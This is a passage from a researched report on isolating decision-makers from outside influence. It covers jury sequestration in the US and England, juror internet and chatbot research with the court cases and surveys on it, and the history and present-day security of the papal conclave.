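The legislature renewed the law twice. By April 1999 the law had spared more than 14,000 people from sequestration and saved nearly $3.5 million. That is about $250 a juror, including staff overtime, so most jurors probably avoided only a night or two. New York therefore tested the effects of giving up a short isolation at the end of a trial, and its results are weak evidence about confinement that lasts for months.

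The savings do not show whether going home harmed any trials, and the experiment was poorly designed for finding out:

- Judges chose which juries could go home, and nobody assigned cases at random. A judge who was worried about a particular jury could keep it in a hotel, which would make separation look safer than it was.
- The most serious cases, in which a defendant has most to gain from reaching a juror, were excluded.
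- A court learns of improper contact only if someone reports it. A juror who talked the case over with a spouse, or looked it up, would probably go unnoticed.
- The courts had campaigned for the change and then evaluated it themselves.

A Bronx case from October 2000, published by Counsel Stack, illustrates the difficulty of detecting whether jurors have followed instructions. The baseball World Series had filled the hotels the court normally used, so the judge sent a sequestered jury home for the weekend and told the jurors to avoid news about the case and report anyone who approached them. On Monday each juror assured the court that they had obeyed, and the jury went on to reach a verdict. Sending the jurors home was a sensible response to the room shortage, but the court had to rely on their own accounts of what they had done.

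In a more serious case in Queens in 2019, Derek Sargeant, on trial for possessing illegal guns, complained of a migraine during deliberations, and the judge sent the jurors home. Less than two hours later, a man in a hat and sunglasses stopped one of them outside his home, handed him a packet of trial documents and told him that Sargeant was innocent. The juror reported it and left the jury because he was afraid and no longer felt able to be impartial. The judge concluded that Sargeant was behind the visit and had probably faked the migraine, and let the other 11 jurors continue. They found Sargeant guilty. New York's highest court approved the judge's decision in November 2025. The court knew of no other case in 342 years in which a defendant had forfeited the right to a jury of twelve (Powelson, 2025, *Queens man lost right to full jury trial, top court rules*).

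Sequestration would probably have prevented that encounter. But the court would have had to confine many other juries to be sure of confining this one, and New York has not returned to that practice. Under the current statute, published by the New York State Senate, a judge can send a deliberating jury home until the second day after the break begins, or the third for good cause. A longer break needs the defendant's consent.

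### Who can serve, and how confinement affects them

Sequestration can change the makeup of a jury before the trial starts. Someone who looks after small children cannot easily move into a hotel, and an employee or shop owner may not be able to stay away from work for months. Welty cites a report that jurors tend to drop out of sequestered trials because of personal hardship. Simpson's lawyers at first opposed sequestration partly because young parents might ask to be excused. Department of Justice Canada mentions a 1995 New York study that found relaxing the sequestration rule let courts seat people they would previously have excused on family or religious grounds.

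None of these sources measures how much sequestration changes a jury's makeup, or whether verdicts change as a result. Losing people who can't serve in isolation could matter more in value deliberation, where members rely more on convictions they already hold. For example, a panel deciding how chatbots should talk to children would be worse off without parents of young children, and those parents would be hard to recruit if members had to live on site.

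Jurors who do serve often find the isolation miserable. One member of the Denny jury ran screaming down the hotel corridor because she could not speak privately with her boyfriend. Jurors from several trials described shouting matches, and small irritations grew when people had nobody else to talk to. Walters said she had liked some of her fellow jurors until deliberations began, and then wanted to kill them.

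Sequestration does not cause all of this distress. Jurors face stress at every stage of even routine trials, according to *Through the Eyes of the Juror*, a manual for courts. Some jurors also found isolation helpful. Kraft's jurors had heard evidence about the torture and murder of 16 young men, and they were glad to move into a hotel for the deliberations. One said it had been hard to go home each night and act normally. Rasmussen, whose Sundays were supervised, still thought sequestration had helped the King jury deliberate.

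Lawyers disagree about how the misery of sequestration affects verdicts. Prosecutors worry that an unhappy juror will block agreement out of spite, while defence lawyers worry that jurors will settle for any verdict that lets them leave. Jurors might also come to favour the prosecution, because the officers who look after them work for the state. Judge Cecil Mills, who had supervised the Los Angeles courts, did not believe that confinement would make anyone vote against their real opinion. These are all guesses by experienced people, and testing them would require comparing similar cases with and without sequestration. Such comparisons are difficult because judges sequester juries when a case is unusual.

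### The Simpson jury

Simpson was accused of murdering his former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman. Judge Lance Ito sequestered the jury because newspapers and television had reported details that might never be admitted as evidence. The jurors spent 266 days in isolation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Simpson Verdicts*, though some accounts give 265.

By April 1995 most of the jurors were so unhappy that they wore black to court in protest. One of them, Lionel Cryer, said isolation had made him "stir-crazy", and he needed hospital treatment for high blood pressure. The court dismissed ten jurors or alternates (substitutes who attend the trial in case a juror leaves) before the trial ended.

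After hearing 126 witnesses, the remaining jurors deliberated for less than four hours and found Simpson not guilty. Neil Vidmar, a jury researcher at Duke University, did not see how they could have evaluated both sides properly in that time. Some lawyers blamed the speed on the jurors' eagerness to go home.

Another explanation, from Munsterman, is that the jurors had in effect been deliberating for a long time. Jurors may not discuss a case before deliberations begin, but he thought that after months together these jurors knew from a raised eyebrow or a weary remark what the others made of the evidence. If he was right, the short deliberation is weaker evidence that the jurors rushed, but sequestration had also undermined the rule that jurors should wait to deliberate until they have heard everything. A group isolated for a long time may start to agree before its formal discussion begins.

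Simpson later faced a civil trial over the same deaths, and those jurors went home every night. The civil trial lost 6 jurors or alternates in 132 days, while the criminal trial lost 10 in 372 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Two Trials*. The civil trial lost people faster, at 4.5 per hundred days compared with 2.7. Courts dismiss jurors for many reasons, including misconduct, so these numbers don't show that sequestration helps keep a jury together, but they make it harder to attribute all the criminal trial's departures to sequestration.

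Estimates of the cost also differ. At the start of the trial, the *Los Angeles Times* calculated that six months would cost at least $518,000, which is almost exactly the price of rooms and meals for 24 people at $120 a day each. Welty gives a final figure of nearly $3 million. Rooms and meals for all 266 days would have cost at most about $770,000, so most of the money must have gone on other things, probably mainly the dozen deputies who guarded the jurors day and night. An institution that wants to supervise people around the clock should expect to spend more on staff than on accommodation. The King jury had cost $204,055, and the jury in Casey Anthony's murder trial in Florida cost an estimated $360,000.

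### Protecting jurors from threats and bribes

The case for sequestration is stronger when someone may try to bribe or frighten a juror. The New York crime boss John Gotti won several acquittals in trials that prosecutors later proved had involved jury tampering and witness intimidation. In 1992 the federal court in Brooklyn sequestered Gotti's jury and kept the jurors' names secret. *How Courts Care for Jurors in High Profile Cases* (U.S. Courts, 2020) reports that there was no sign of tampering and that the jury found Gotti guilty on all 13 charges. Because the court used both measures at once, keeping the names secret may have done as much as sequestration to prevent tampering. The isolation was also incomplete, since the judge, Leo Glasser, let jurors who asked see their spouses in private throughout the trial.

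Judge Anna Brown used a milder arrangement in Oregon for the trials that followed the armed occupation of a wildlife refuge in 2016. The defendants' supporters were making persistent threats. Brown identified jurors by number, let them sleep at home if they wished and had others collected from a hotel or an agreed pickup point. The court sat four days a week so that jurors had time for their own affairs. They could keep their phones but could not use them in the courtroom or to look up the case. The arrangement protected jurors from threats in and around the courthouse, but it relied on trusting them to avoid news.

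In Minnesota, a judge ordered sequestration only after someone had tried to bribe a juror. Seven people were on trial in 2024 over the theft of more than $40 million meant to feed children during the pandemic. One conspirator watched the juror's house and sent the others a map of where she parked, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. On the Sunday before the case went to the jury, a woman left $120,000 in cash with the juror's father-in-law and promised more for an acquittal. The juror called the police. In March 2026, a judge sentenced one of the plotters to nearly five years in prison, according to MPR News' *Feeding Our Future juror describes deliberations, bribery shock* (2026).

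Keeping the jurors in a hotel would have made the $120,000 bribe much harder to deliver, but it would have kept them from home for the six weeks the trial had already lasted. The judge, Nancy Brasel, replaced the juror the bribe was meant for and sequestered the rest. That evening another juror phoned home to explain why she would be away, and a relative asked whether it was because of the bribe, which she had not known about. Brasel had to replace her too, according to Fortune's *Feds are seeking the person who left $120,000 in cash* (2024).

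## Do jurors obey when told to avoid the internet and chatbots?

Most jurors go home every evening, so courts rely on telling them what not to read, ask or discuss. Most jurors probably obey. Estimates of the share who disobey range from zero to 56%, depending on whom researchers asked and what they asked about. Courts seldom learn of a breach unless a juror mentions it to someone.

### What judges tell jurors

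Judges usually adapt their instructions from a model text. The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury*, written for federal courts in the western United States, is typical. Jurors may tell their family and employer that they are on a jury and how long the trial should last, but nothing about the case. They must not follow news about it or do any research, even in a dictionary. A juror who comes across a news report should turn away and tell the judge. If outside information reaches any juror, the jury should notify the court in a signed note. The judge also explains that the rules exist because lawyers can't challenge something a juror found at home the way they can question a witness in court.

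The rule forbids jurors to research the case but lets them use the internet for other things. An AI-free panel would probably need a complete ban, because it has no closed record to separate forbidden research from permitted use. A complete ban is easier to understand but harder to live with.

Courts have been slow to mention AI by name. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, last updated in August 2026, lists Facebook and TikTok but no chatbot. The Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026) forbids jurors to use "any other electronic tools" and leaves judges to add current examples, though its suggestions still include the BlackBerry. By contrast, the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025) would ban "artificial intelligence (AI) such as ChatGPT" in civil trials, 24 hours a day until the verdict. The court invited comments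 on the proposal but received none.

When California's courts were revising their civil jury instructions, the California Lawyers Association (2026) asked them to add "applications" to the list of forbidden tools, so that the ban would also cover offline software. The addition is useful because some language models run on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. A general ban on research already covers chatbots, but a juror who asks one to explain a difficult word may not think of that as research. National Law Review advises lawyers to request an instruction that names generative AI.

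### Penalties for jurors

Judges can hold a juror who disobeys in contempt of court and impose a fine or a jail sentence. Justia's *CALCRIM No. 101. Cautionary Admonitions*, the warning for criminal trials in California, cites this power. Law & Crime reported that one American juror had to pay more than $11,000 after doing research that caused a mistrial, meaning the judge ended the trial without a verdict.

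England also relied on contempt until 2015. In 2012 the High Court jailed Theodora Dallas, a university lecturer, for six months for looking up a defendant's past and telling other jurors about it. Parliament then made juror research a crime in its own right, as the Law Commission's *Contempt of court* had recommended. Under section 20A of the Juries Act, jurors commit an offence if they deliberately seek information that they know, or ought to know, may be relevant to the case. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Passing the results to other jurors is a separate offence. The Act's examples of seeking information include "asking a question", which seems broad enough to cover a chatbot, although Parliament wrote the section seven years before ChatGPT appeared.

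Penalties deter jurors only if they expect to be caught, which depends largely on other jurors reporting them. Cheryl Thomas, who leads the Jury Project at University College London, found that jurors were less likely to report a colleague's misuse of the internet or social media than bullying or possible jury tampering, because they felt uncomfortable reporting it. Jurors were also reluctant to speak up in a case described by New York Appellate Digest (2026), in which one juror had made improper comments to the others despite the judge's warnings. When the judge questioned the jury, many jurors hesitated to say what had happened, some denied hearing anything, and one gave contradictory answers. All the jurors promised that they could still be fair, but the judge declared a mistrial and the appeal court upheld it.

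### What happens to the verdict: the Remmer presumption

A court that discovers outside influence on a jury also has to decide whether the verdict can stand. The leading American case is *Remmer v. United States* (1954). During a trial for tax evasion, someone suggested to a juror that he could profit from a verdict in the defendant's favour. The judge told the prosecutors, and the FBI investigated while the trial went on. The defence learned about this from a newspaper after the jury had convicted.

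The Supreme Court held that courts in criminal cases must presume that private contact with a juror about the matter on trial was prejudicial unless the government shows it was harmless. This helps defendants, who usually can't prove what went on in a juror's mind.

The presumption that outside information prejudiced the jury has weakened since 1954. Federal appeal courts disagree about how much of it survived Supreme Court rulings in 1982 and 1993, and about whether it applies when jurors do the research themselves. Under the federal rules of evidence, jurors may testify that outside information reached them, but not about how it affected their deliberations or votes. The judge therefore has to estimate how it would have affected a typical juror.

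Appeal courts rarely second-guess that estimate. In considering a claim that a prospective juror's remarks had tainted a jury, the Fifth Circuit (2026) repeated that it gives "great weight" to a trial judge's finding that outside material did not influence the jury.

### How many jurors look things up?

The main surveys differ in whom they asked and in what they counted:

| People surveyed | Behaviour | Result |
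|---|---|---|
| 239 jurors in London, 2012–13 | Their own internet use during the trial | 6% looked up legal terms, 1% the crime scene and 1% the parties |
| US federal judges, 2011 | Jurors' use of social media, if the judge knew of any | 5.9% of judges knew of a case |
| 494 US federal judges, 2014 | The same | 33 judges, or 7%, knew of a case |
| 10 New Hampshire judges, 2014 | Jurors' use of the internet or social media | 3 judges had met it |
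| Jurors in 13 trials | Their own online research | None admitted any |
| Former jurors online, anonymously | Their own online research on issues related to the trial | 56% admitted it |

The London figures come from Thomas, whose team interviewed jurors after 20 verdicts, according to the Law Gazette. English juries have 12 members, so the sample includes almost everyone on those juries. Thomson Reuters' *Almost a quarter of jurors confused about rule on internet use* (2013) gives the results in detail. The 6% covers only jurors who looked up legal terms and would be about 14 people. Looking up "intent" breaks the rules and could mislead a jury, but it is much less serious than discovering that the defendant has a previous conviction.

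One juror who looks something up can bring the information into the jury room, so even a small share of jurors can affect many juries. If the 6% were scattered at random, about half of all 12-person juries would include someone who had looked up a legal term, and about one in nine would include someone who had looked up the parties.

Jurors seem to do more research when a case is high-profile. Thomas surveyed 668 jurors for an earlier UCL study, according to the Ministry of Justice. In high-profile cases, 12% admitted looking online for information about their trial, compared with 5% in ordinary cases. More jurors said they had seen such information than said they had looked for it, either because some came across it by accident or because that was easier to admit.

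The American surveys of judges measured something narrower, the share of judges who knew of jurors using social media during trials or deliberations. Dunn (2014) reports that 33 of 494 federal judges did, and *Jury's Still Out on Juror Internet Use* (2014) compares this with the nearly identical result from 2011. This 7% is not a share of jurors or trials, because a judge who presided over 50 trials without a breach and one with a breach counts the same as a judge who saw ten breaches. The judges could also report only the breaches they had found out about, and they acknowledged that jurors are hard to police.

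The law student Brooke Lovett Shilo surveyed 10 of the 19 judges on New Hampshire's Superior Court, and three had encountered online misconduct by jurors, according to *Small Survey Shows Juror Misconduct Online May Be a Big Problem* (2014). If one judge had answered differently, the result would have changed by ten percentage points. *Jurors and New Media*, a much larger study by Hannaford-Agor, Trochesset and colleagues for the National Center for State Courts, surveyed 451 judges and 376 lawyers. A larger sample makes the results more precise, but it still misses any online research by jurors that no judge or lawyer heard about.

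The 56% figure is the hardest to interpret. Holland & Hart, a law firm, cites it from an anonymous online survey without giving the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. Anonymity probably made people more honest. But "issues relating to their trial" could include the courthouse car park or a medical condition that a witness mentioned, and people who answer online surveys may use the internet more than the average juror. In the same article, the firm gives a range of 7% to 10% from published studies and warns that people tend to give answers that make them look good.

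Thomas's London survey is the most useful of these because she asked almost everyone on a known set of juries about particular actions. It probably undercounts disobedience, since jurors had to admit to something they could be punished for. It predates chatbots by a decade, so it doesn't measure how many jurors use them now.

Jurors disobeyed in similar ways before the internet. King (1996), in *Juror Delinquency in Criminal Trials in America, 1796-1996*, surveyed 562 trial judges in 1995. In most cities, a majority of the judges thought misconduct affected few cases. But newspapers had recently reported jurors visiting crime scenes and reading forbidden articles, and one juror had bitten another's arm to study the tooth marks.

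### Clearer rules, and help for jurors who are confused

Some jurors break the rule because they misunderstand it. In Thomas's survey, 23% of jurors misunderstood it, but 16% thought it was stricter than it is and banned all internet use, even email. Only about 7% misunderstood it in a way that might lead them to break it: 5% thought there were no restrictions, and 2% thought they could research the case as long as it did not influence them.

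Thomas's work later led the English courts to introduce a written notice on jurors' legal responsibilities. The UK Government's *Response to Call for Evidence on the Impact of Social Media* (2019) reports that almost all jurors in the pilot understood the rules, and suggests that they may therefore be less likely to see prejudicial posts. That is plausible, but a test of understanding doesn't measure what jurors do at home. In *HM Solicitor General v Stoddart*, the Solicitor General had to take a juror to court despite the warnings given at Newcastle Crown Court in 2014. The juror had watched a video warning against internet research, and the waiting room displayed notices and press reports about jurors in trouble.

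Jurors may also look things up because they are confused. About half of those in Thomas's survey wanted more guidance on what to do if they were confused about a legal issue, and looking up legal terms was the most common breach. Every juror who had received written directions on the law found them helpful. Holland & Hart recommends explaining the reasons for the ban and letting jurors take notes and question witnesses, so that they have less reason to investigate on their own. Organisers of an AI-free panel could similarly have someone available to explain terms and answer factual questions, including in the evening, when members would otherwise be tempted to ask a chatbot.

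### People v. Neulander: 7,000 texts and one alternate juror

Robert Neulander, a doctor near Syracuse, New York, went on trial in 2015 for murdering his wife. The judge repeatedly told jurors not to discuss the case and to report anyone who tried to discuss it with them. During the trial one juror sent and received about 7,000 text messages, hundreds of them about the case. Her father texted her, "Make sure he's guilty!" She also visited local news sites that were covering the trial. The jury found Neulander guilty.

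After the verdict, an alternate juror revealed that she had been texting about the case. The juror then tried to hide what she had done:

- She swore in a written statement that she had followed the judge's instructions.
- She supplied copies of her text conversations with some of the messages removed.
- She deleted other messages from her phone, along with her browsing history.
- She lied under oath when the court questioned her.

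Forensic examiners recovered many of the messages but not the browsing history, so the court never learned exactly what the juror had read. The trial judge found that she had committed misconduct but let the conviction stand. An appeal court ordered a new trial for Neulander, and New York's highest court unanimously upheld that order in 2019. A second jury convicted him in 2022.

Although the juror was exceptionally careless, the court discovered the breach only because the alternate noticed it and decided to speak up, and because the phone still held recoverable messages. If the alternate had kept quiet, the trial would have been recorded as one in which the jury obeyed. The surveys have a related weakness, because someone willing to lie to a judge under oath would probably also lie on a questionnaire.

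Questioning a whole jury can reveal violations the court didn't know about. *Juror and Jury Use of New Media*, a study by Hannaford-Agor, Rottman and Waters for the National Center for State Courts, describes a Florida case in which a juror had done research. The judge questioned the other 11 and found that eight of them had too. One case can't establish how common this is, but nine of the 12 jurors had broken the rule.

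Sequestering the jurors without their phones would have prevented most of what happened in Neulander's trial. A court that doesn't sequester jurors can take their phones away during the day, but *The Jury Is Being Killed by the Internet* (Samuels, 2020) points out that the court has no control over them at home.

### Chatbots reach the jury pool

In June 2026 a judge in Georgia stopped jury selection in the trial of Lacy Boles, who is accused of murdering her husband in 2019. A prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and told others who were waiting to be questioned, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026). The judge held the prospective juror in contempt, sent the whole group home and moved the trial to November. The breach happened before anyone had heard evidence, so an institution that enforces its rules only once the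 formal process begins would have missed it.

The same week, a Los Angeles judge declared a mistrial in a civil case against the singer Chris Brown, whose former housekeeper was suing over an attack by a guard dog. A juror had researched the case online and shared the results with other jurors (Curcio, 2026, *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct*).

In both cases the person had told other people. Someone who asks a chatbot and tells no one is much less likely to get caught, so the known cases probably overrepresent talkative jurors. As of June 2026, National Law Review had found no report of a court overturning a civil verdict because a juror used AI. That could mean few jurors do it or few get caught.

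A dispute in Massachusetts shows how little evidence of a juror's phone use a court may be able to recover. Lindsay Clancy was on trial for murdering her three children, and the judge declared a mistrial in September 2026 after 11 jurors wanted to find her not criminally responsible and one wanted to convict. Casey (2026) reports in *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror* that her lawyer alleges this juror used a phone during deliberations. The allegation is unproven, and the defence has an obvious reason to look for misconduct by the one person who disagreed. The lawyer asked for records of the juror's calls and texts between 8 a.m. and 4:30 p.m. on the days when the jury deliberated. Those records would show whom the juror contacted, but not questions typed into an app or anything done in the evening.

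### Why a chatbot's answer is hard to reconstruct

If a juror reads a newspaper article online, the judge and both lawyers can usually find and read the same text, then argue about its accuracy and how much harm it did. Courts can also restrict online material before jurors see it. In 2015 an English judge ended the murder trial of two teenage girls because of hostile Facebook comments beneath news reports. For the retrial, the Court of Appeal banned news organisations from putting reports of the case on their Facebook pages and made them turn off comments on their own sites. New Zealand's courts can order a website to remove a particular article.

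These methods depend on knowing where the material is. In *Why AI might pose a risk to a fair trial*, retired New Zealand judge Harvey (2025) points out that a chatbot's answer has no fixed web address and doesn't exist until someone asks for it. A court therefore can't order its removal before the trial. Harvey also notes that the answer varies with the wording of the question and can change as developers update the model.

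A court can't reliably recover a chatbot's answer by repeating the juror's question afterwards. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer a minute later. The answer may also depend on the juror's earlier questions in the conversation, what the chatbot has stored about the juror, and the web pages it found that day. According to National Law Review, a court needs to establish which chatbot the juror used, what the juror asked, what the answer was and how it affected the deliberations. If the juror visited a web page instead, its address is often enough to establish which source the juror used, what they looked up and what it said.

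A saved chatbot conversation would make the court's work easier because it records exactly what the juror asked and what the chatbot answered, whereas a browsing history shows that someone opened a page but not which parts they read. However, the juror can delete the conversation, as the Neulander juror deleted her messages. The company may still have a copy, but only for a limited time, and the court would have to know which company to ask. If the model ran on the juror's own laptop, there may be no other copy.

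Chatbots may also be more persuasive than the sources jurors used to consult. National Law Review argues that most people know a Wikipedia article is informal, but a chatbot can answer a question about negligence in confident legal language, with citations. The chatbot may describe the law of the wrong state or invent a case, and a juror is unlikely to notice. Looking up a legal term was the most common breach in London even when jurors had to search through web pages, and a chatbot makes it much easier.

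## How is a papal conclave sealed, and does the seal hold?

Cardinals under 80 elect the pope in almost complete isolation. They move into guesthouses in the Vatican, give up their phones and vote in the Sistine Chapel until someone has two-thirds of the votes. As far as outsiders can tell, little or nothing reaches them while they vote. The rules have worked much less well at keeping the votes secret afterwards.

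### Viterbo, 1268–71

When Pope Clement IV died in 1268 in Viterbo, a town north of Rome, custom required the cardinals to elect his successor there. They met once a day in the bishop's palace to vote, then went back to their lodgings. They disagreed about French power in Italy, and neither side had enough votes to win. The townspeople had to pay for the cardinals' food and lodging, and their taxes went up, according to The Journal's *The extreme measures taken to ensure the secrecy of the conclave* (2025).

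In late 1269 the town's magistrates locked the cardinals in the palace. In the version most people know, they also cut the cardinals' food to bread and water and took off the roof. A letter from the time supports part of this. On 8 June 1270 the cardinals asked the magistrates to release Henry of Segusio, who was ill, from the "uncovered palace". That is good evidence for the confinement and the missing roof. Other details are shakier:

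- Accounts of the bread and water disagree about who ordered it. Some blame Charles of Anjou, the French prince who ruled southern Italy and who stayed in Viterbo throughout the election.
- A famous joke about the roof, that the Holy Spirit couldn't reach the cardinals unless someone removed it, comes from Onofrio Panvinio, who wrote in the sixteenth century.
- Stories that the cardinals considered or nearly elected two future saints, Philip Benizi and Bonaventure, come from the saints' later biographers.

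The cardinals took more than a year and a half to choose a pope after the magistrates confined them. In September 1271, under pressure from the king of France and other rulers, they handed the decision to a committee of six. The committee chose Teobaldo Visconti, who was not a cardinal and was away on crusade. He became Gregory X, 1,006 days after Clement's death. Three of the 20 cardinals had died by then. This is the most famous case of forcing a group to agree by making it uncomfortable, but it is weak evidence that doing so works, because the deadlock ended when the cardinals changed their procedure.

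### The 1274 decree: less food every few days

Gregory turned the lock-in into law at the Second Council of Lyon in 1274. The decree is known as *Ubi periculum*, "where there is danger", after its opening words. An English translation in Arcane Knowledge's *Second Council of Lyons (1274)* sets out the procedure:

1. The cardinals wait ten days for absent colleagues.
2. They move into the dead pope's palace with one servant each and live in a single room, without partitions or curtains. The doors stay locked, and food comes through a window.
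3. If they have not elected a pope after three days, they get only one dish at each of their two daily meals.
4. After five more days they get only bread, wine and water until they finish.

The cardinals also lost their income from the papal treasury during the election. The city's rulers had to swear a public oath to enforce all this. If they cheated, they lost their offices and any land they held from the Church, and the city lost its bishopric. Gregory also forbade the rulers to treat the cardinals more harshly than the decree allowed, perhaps with Viterbo in mind.

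The seal's first purpose was to speed up the election. The decree began with the damage that long vacancies had done to the Church and required the cardinals to devote themselves to "hastening the election". But it already contained a rule against outside influence. Anyone who sent a cardinal a message or spoke to one secretly was automatically excommunicated, which meant exclusion from the Church's sacraments.

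The decree lasted two years. Adrian V suspended it at the cardinals' urging in July 1276, the day after he was elected under it. He meant to revise it but died five weeks later, and the next pope revoked it. Celestine V brought it back in 1294, after an election that had taken more than two years, and his successor made it a lasting part of church law. Many of its provisions still form the basis of conclave law, according to New Advent, an online Catholic encyclopedia.

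The repeal and return allow a rough comparison. The table gives the time from each pope's death or resignation to the election of the next.

| Period | Was the decree in force? | Length of each vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1268–71 | Not yet written | 33 months |
| January and July 1276 | Yes | 12 days, 19 days |
| August 1276 to July 1294 | No | 3 weeks, 6 months, 6 months, 5 days, 10 months, 27 months |
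| December 1294 and 1303 | Yes | 11 days, 11 days |
| 1304–16 | Yes | 11 months, 27 months |

The first four vacancies under the decree were short, and the compulsory wait took up about ten days of each. Hunger can't explain three of the four, because the cardinals chose a pope on the first ballot, before anyone could have cut their food. They may have hurried because they expected the cuts, but they could also have reached agreement during the wait. Events outside the conclave also mattered in 1303, when the French king's men had just manhandled Boniface VIII and the cardinals had second thoughts about choosing anyone hostile to the king.

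There were exceptions. In 1285 the cardinals took five days to elect a pope with no decree in force, and after 1304 they twice took most of a year or longer with it. Armed men attacked the conclave of 1314 and the cardinals scattered, so nobody confined them for much of that vacancy. The decree probably helped when the cardinals were already close to agreement and the local authorities enforced it, but it seems to have done little for a badly divided group.

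### The emperor's veto of 1903

By 1903 the main worry was outside influence. Several Catholic monarchs claimed the right to veto a candidate for pope. During that year's conclave, Cardinal Jan Puzyna of Kraków announced that the emperor of Austria objected to Cardinal Mariano Rampolla, a leading candidate who had run the Vatican's diplomacy.

Rampolla still gained supporters after the veto, but the veto very likely influenced the final choice, according to Catholic World Report's *Are the cardinals forever bound to not reveal the results*. Nobody can know whether he would have reached two-thirds without it. The cardinals elected Giuseppe Sarto, who became Pius X and promptly abolished the veto.

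An elector brought this veto in with him, so locks and guards could not have stopped it. To prevent another, the Church had to restrain the electors themselves. Each elector now swears not to support any interference in the election by secular authorities or by "any group of persons or individuals", as quoted by Omnes, a Catholic magazine. The oath makes it harder for a cardinal to speak openly for a government, but it can't stop him from privately sharing the government's opinion.

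### The current rules

John Paul II wrote the present rules, *Universi Dominici Gregis*, in 1996. Benedict XVI's *Normas Nonnullas* (2013), issued six days before he resigned, made the latest changes that affect secrecy.

The rules close the Sistine Chapel and the cardinals' guesthouse, the Casa Santa Marta, to anyone without permission. Nobody may approach the cardinals as they travel between the two. Some staff stay inside, including the secretary of the College of Cardinals, the masters of ceremonies and two members of religious orders who look after the sacristy. For the 2025 conclave, *Notice from the Office of Liturgical Celebrations* (Ravelli, 2025) also summoned confessors, doctors, nurses, cleaners, drivers and lift attendants to take the oath. The Journal put the staff at 70 to 80 people, who stay overnight and have no contact with their families.

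The cardinals may not send or receive letters, emails or messages, or make phone calls. Besmond de Senneville (2025) explains in *Are conclaves really secret?* that they also may not read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television. The rules make an exception for "very serious and urgent reasons", and the cardinals themselves decide what qualifies. John Paul II ordered "trustworthy" technicians to check the chapel and the rooms around it for bugs, according to the Associated Press.

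The cardinals pray and vote in silence in the chapel, then exchange opinions on the candidates over lunch and dinner, according to Rome Reports' *Top Secret Conclave* (2025). Most of the deliberation therefore takes place in the guesthouse, which needs sealing as carefully as the chapel.

Cardinals no longer get worse food the longer they take, but they still face some pressure to finish. If a long series of ballots fails, they take a day for prayer and discussion. After that, they can vote only for the two men who led the previous ballot, neither of whom can vote. The winner still needs two-thirds of the votes.

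Staff swear not to record anything and to keep everything about the voting secret for life unless a pope releases them. Since 2013, breaking this oath has meant automatic excommunication. Before that, the next pope chose the punishment.

Sources disagree about whether excommunication also applies to the cardinals, who take a separate oath. SIR's *Total secrecy*, from the Italian bishops' news agency, says it does. The canon lawyer Edward Peters argued in CanonLaw.info's *Violating conclave secrecy* (2005) that church law set no penalty for a cardinal who broke his oath. He took the same view after the 2013 change, writing that such cardinals are "accountable to God for their deed", as quoted in Cathcon's *Canon lawyer believes leading supporter of Pope in Conclave violated the oath* (2013). Benedict XVI's wording supports Peters's view, since it attaches excommunication to the staff oath.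 If Peters is right, church law punishes staff more heavily than cardinals for breaking secrecy.

Peters also doubted that heavier penalties were the right solution. He thought that lawmakers tend to raise penalties when a law is hard to enforce, and that excommunication is too severe for some leaks.

### What the Vatican did in May 2025

The conclave that elected Leo XIV began on 7 May 2025 with 133 electors from 70 countries. The Vatican confirmed several of the security measures:

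- The cardinals slept in the Casa Santa Marta and an older building next to it, and the Vatican's police secured the Sistine Chapel in advance, according to the Holy See Press Office (2025).
- From 3 p.m. on 7 May, the Vatican's civil administration had the mobile signal switched off across its territory until after the announcement of the new pope. Deccan Chronicle's *Vatican To Cut Phone Signal During Conclave* quotes its statement. St Peter's Square, where the crowds were waiting, kept its signal.
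- The cardinals' phones stayed at the Casa Santa Marta until the end, as the Vatican spokesman Matteo Bruni confirmed in LiberoReporter's *Maximum secrecy for the election of the new Pope* (2025).

The Vatican has only two mobile phone sites, one belonging to TIM and one to Vodafone, according to Ara's *Why couldn't the conclave be hacked?* (2025), so switching off the signal was fairly easy.

Accounts differ on how the cardinals gave up their phones. The Journal reported that officials confiscated them and put them in sealed bags labelled with each cardinal's name. According to Ara, Bruni said that officials would not confiscate anything or search anyone, and that the cardinals were merely "invited" to leave their devices in their rooms. Several cardinals overslept on the first day because they had relied on their phones to wake them, and the Vatican had to hand out alarm clocks, which suggests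 that the phones were out of reach. The story comes from a book about the conclave by the journalists Elisabetta Piqué and Gerard O'Connell, which the National Catholic Reporter reviewed.

Evidence for the more dramatic technology, such as jammers that drown out phone signals with radio noise, comes mostly from press reports. Braithwaite, Danaher and Lamb, in *Vatican to deactivate mobile phone signal ahead of secret meeting*, cite a report by the Italian news agency ANSA of jammers around the Sistine Chapel. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Absolute secrecy, on pain of excommunication* also places them at Santa Marta, and The Journal mentions reports of jammers under the chapel's temporary floor.

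The story about the floor is at least 20 years old. Shortly before the 2013 conclave, the Vatican correspondent John Thavis told a reporter that a Swiss Guard had given him that location in 2005, according to a story carried by WGBH. Thavis added that the jammers might have moved since then and that officials were "very coy" about them. SIR found no official confirmation of two other measures the press has often described, a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves) and high-tech film on the windows.

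The Vatican has good reason to be vague, because an intruder who knew where the jammers were could plan around them. But the vagueness makes the conclave harder to copy, because outsiders can't tell which of these measures were effective. For a group that wanted to avoid AI, collecting devices would matter more than jamming signals, because a language model can run offline on a laptop.

### The phone in the cassock

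The seal had at least one gap. According to Piqué and O'Connell, security staff detected an active mobile connection inside the chapel just before the first vote, and one of the older cardinals then found a phone in his pocket and handed it over. Interaksyon's *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo* (2026) reports that their book does not name him or suggest that he had a motive, and that the Vatican did not respond to a request for comment.

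If the account is accurate, the Vatican's trust in the cardinals failed because of forgetfulness, and its equipment detected the mistake. A thorough search at the door would have detected it sooner, but the Vatican has been reluctant to search cardinals. In 2013 a spokesman denied newspaper reports that guards would search them.

A court that lets jurors go home has no equipment to catch a juror who looks something up.

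### Leaked ballots

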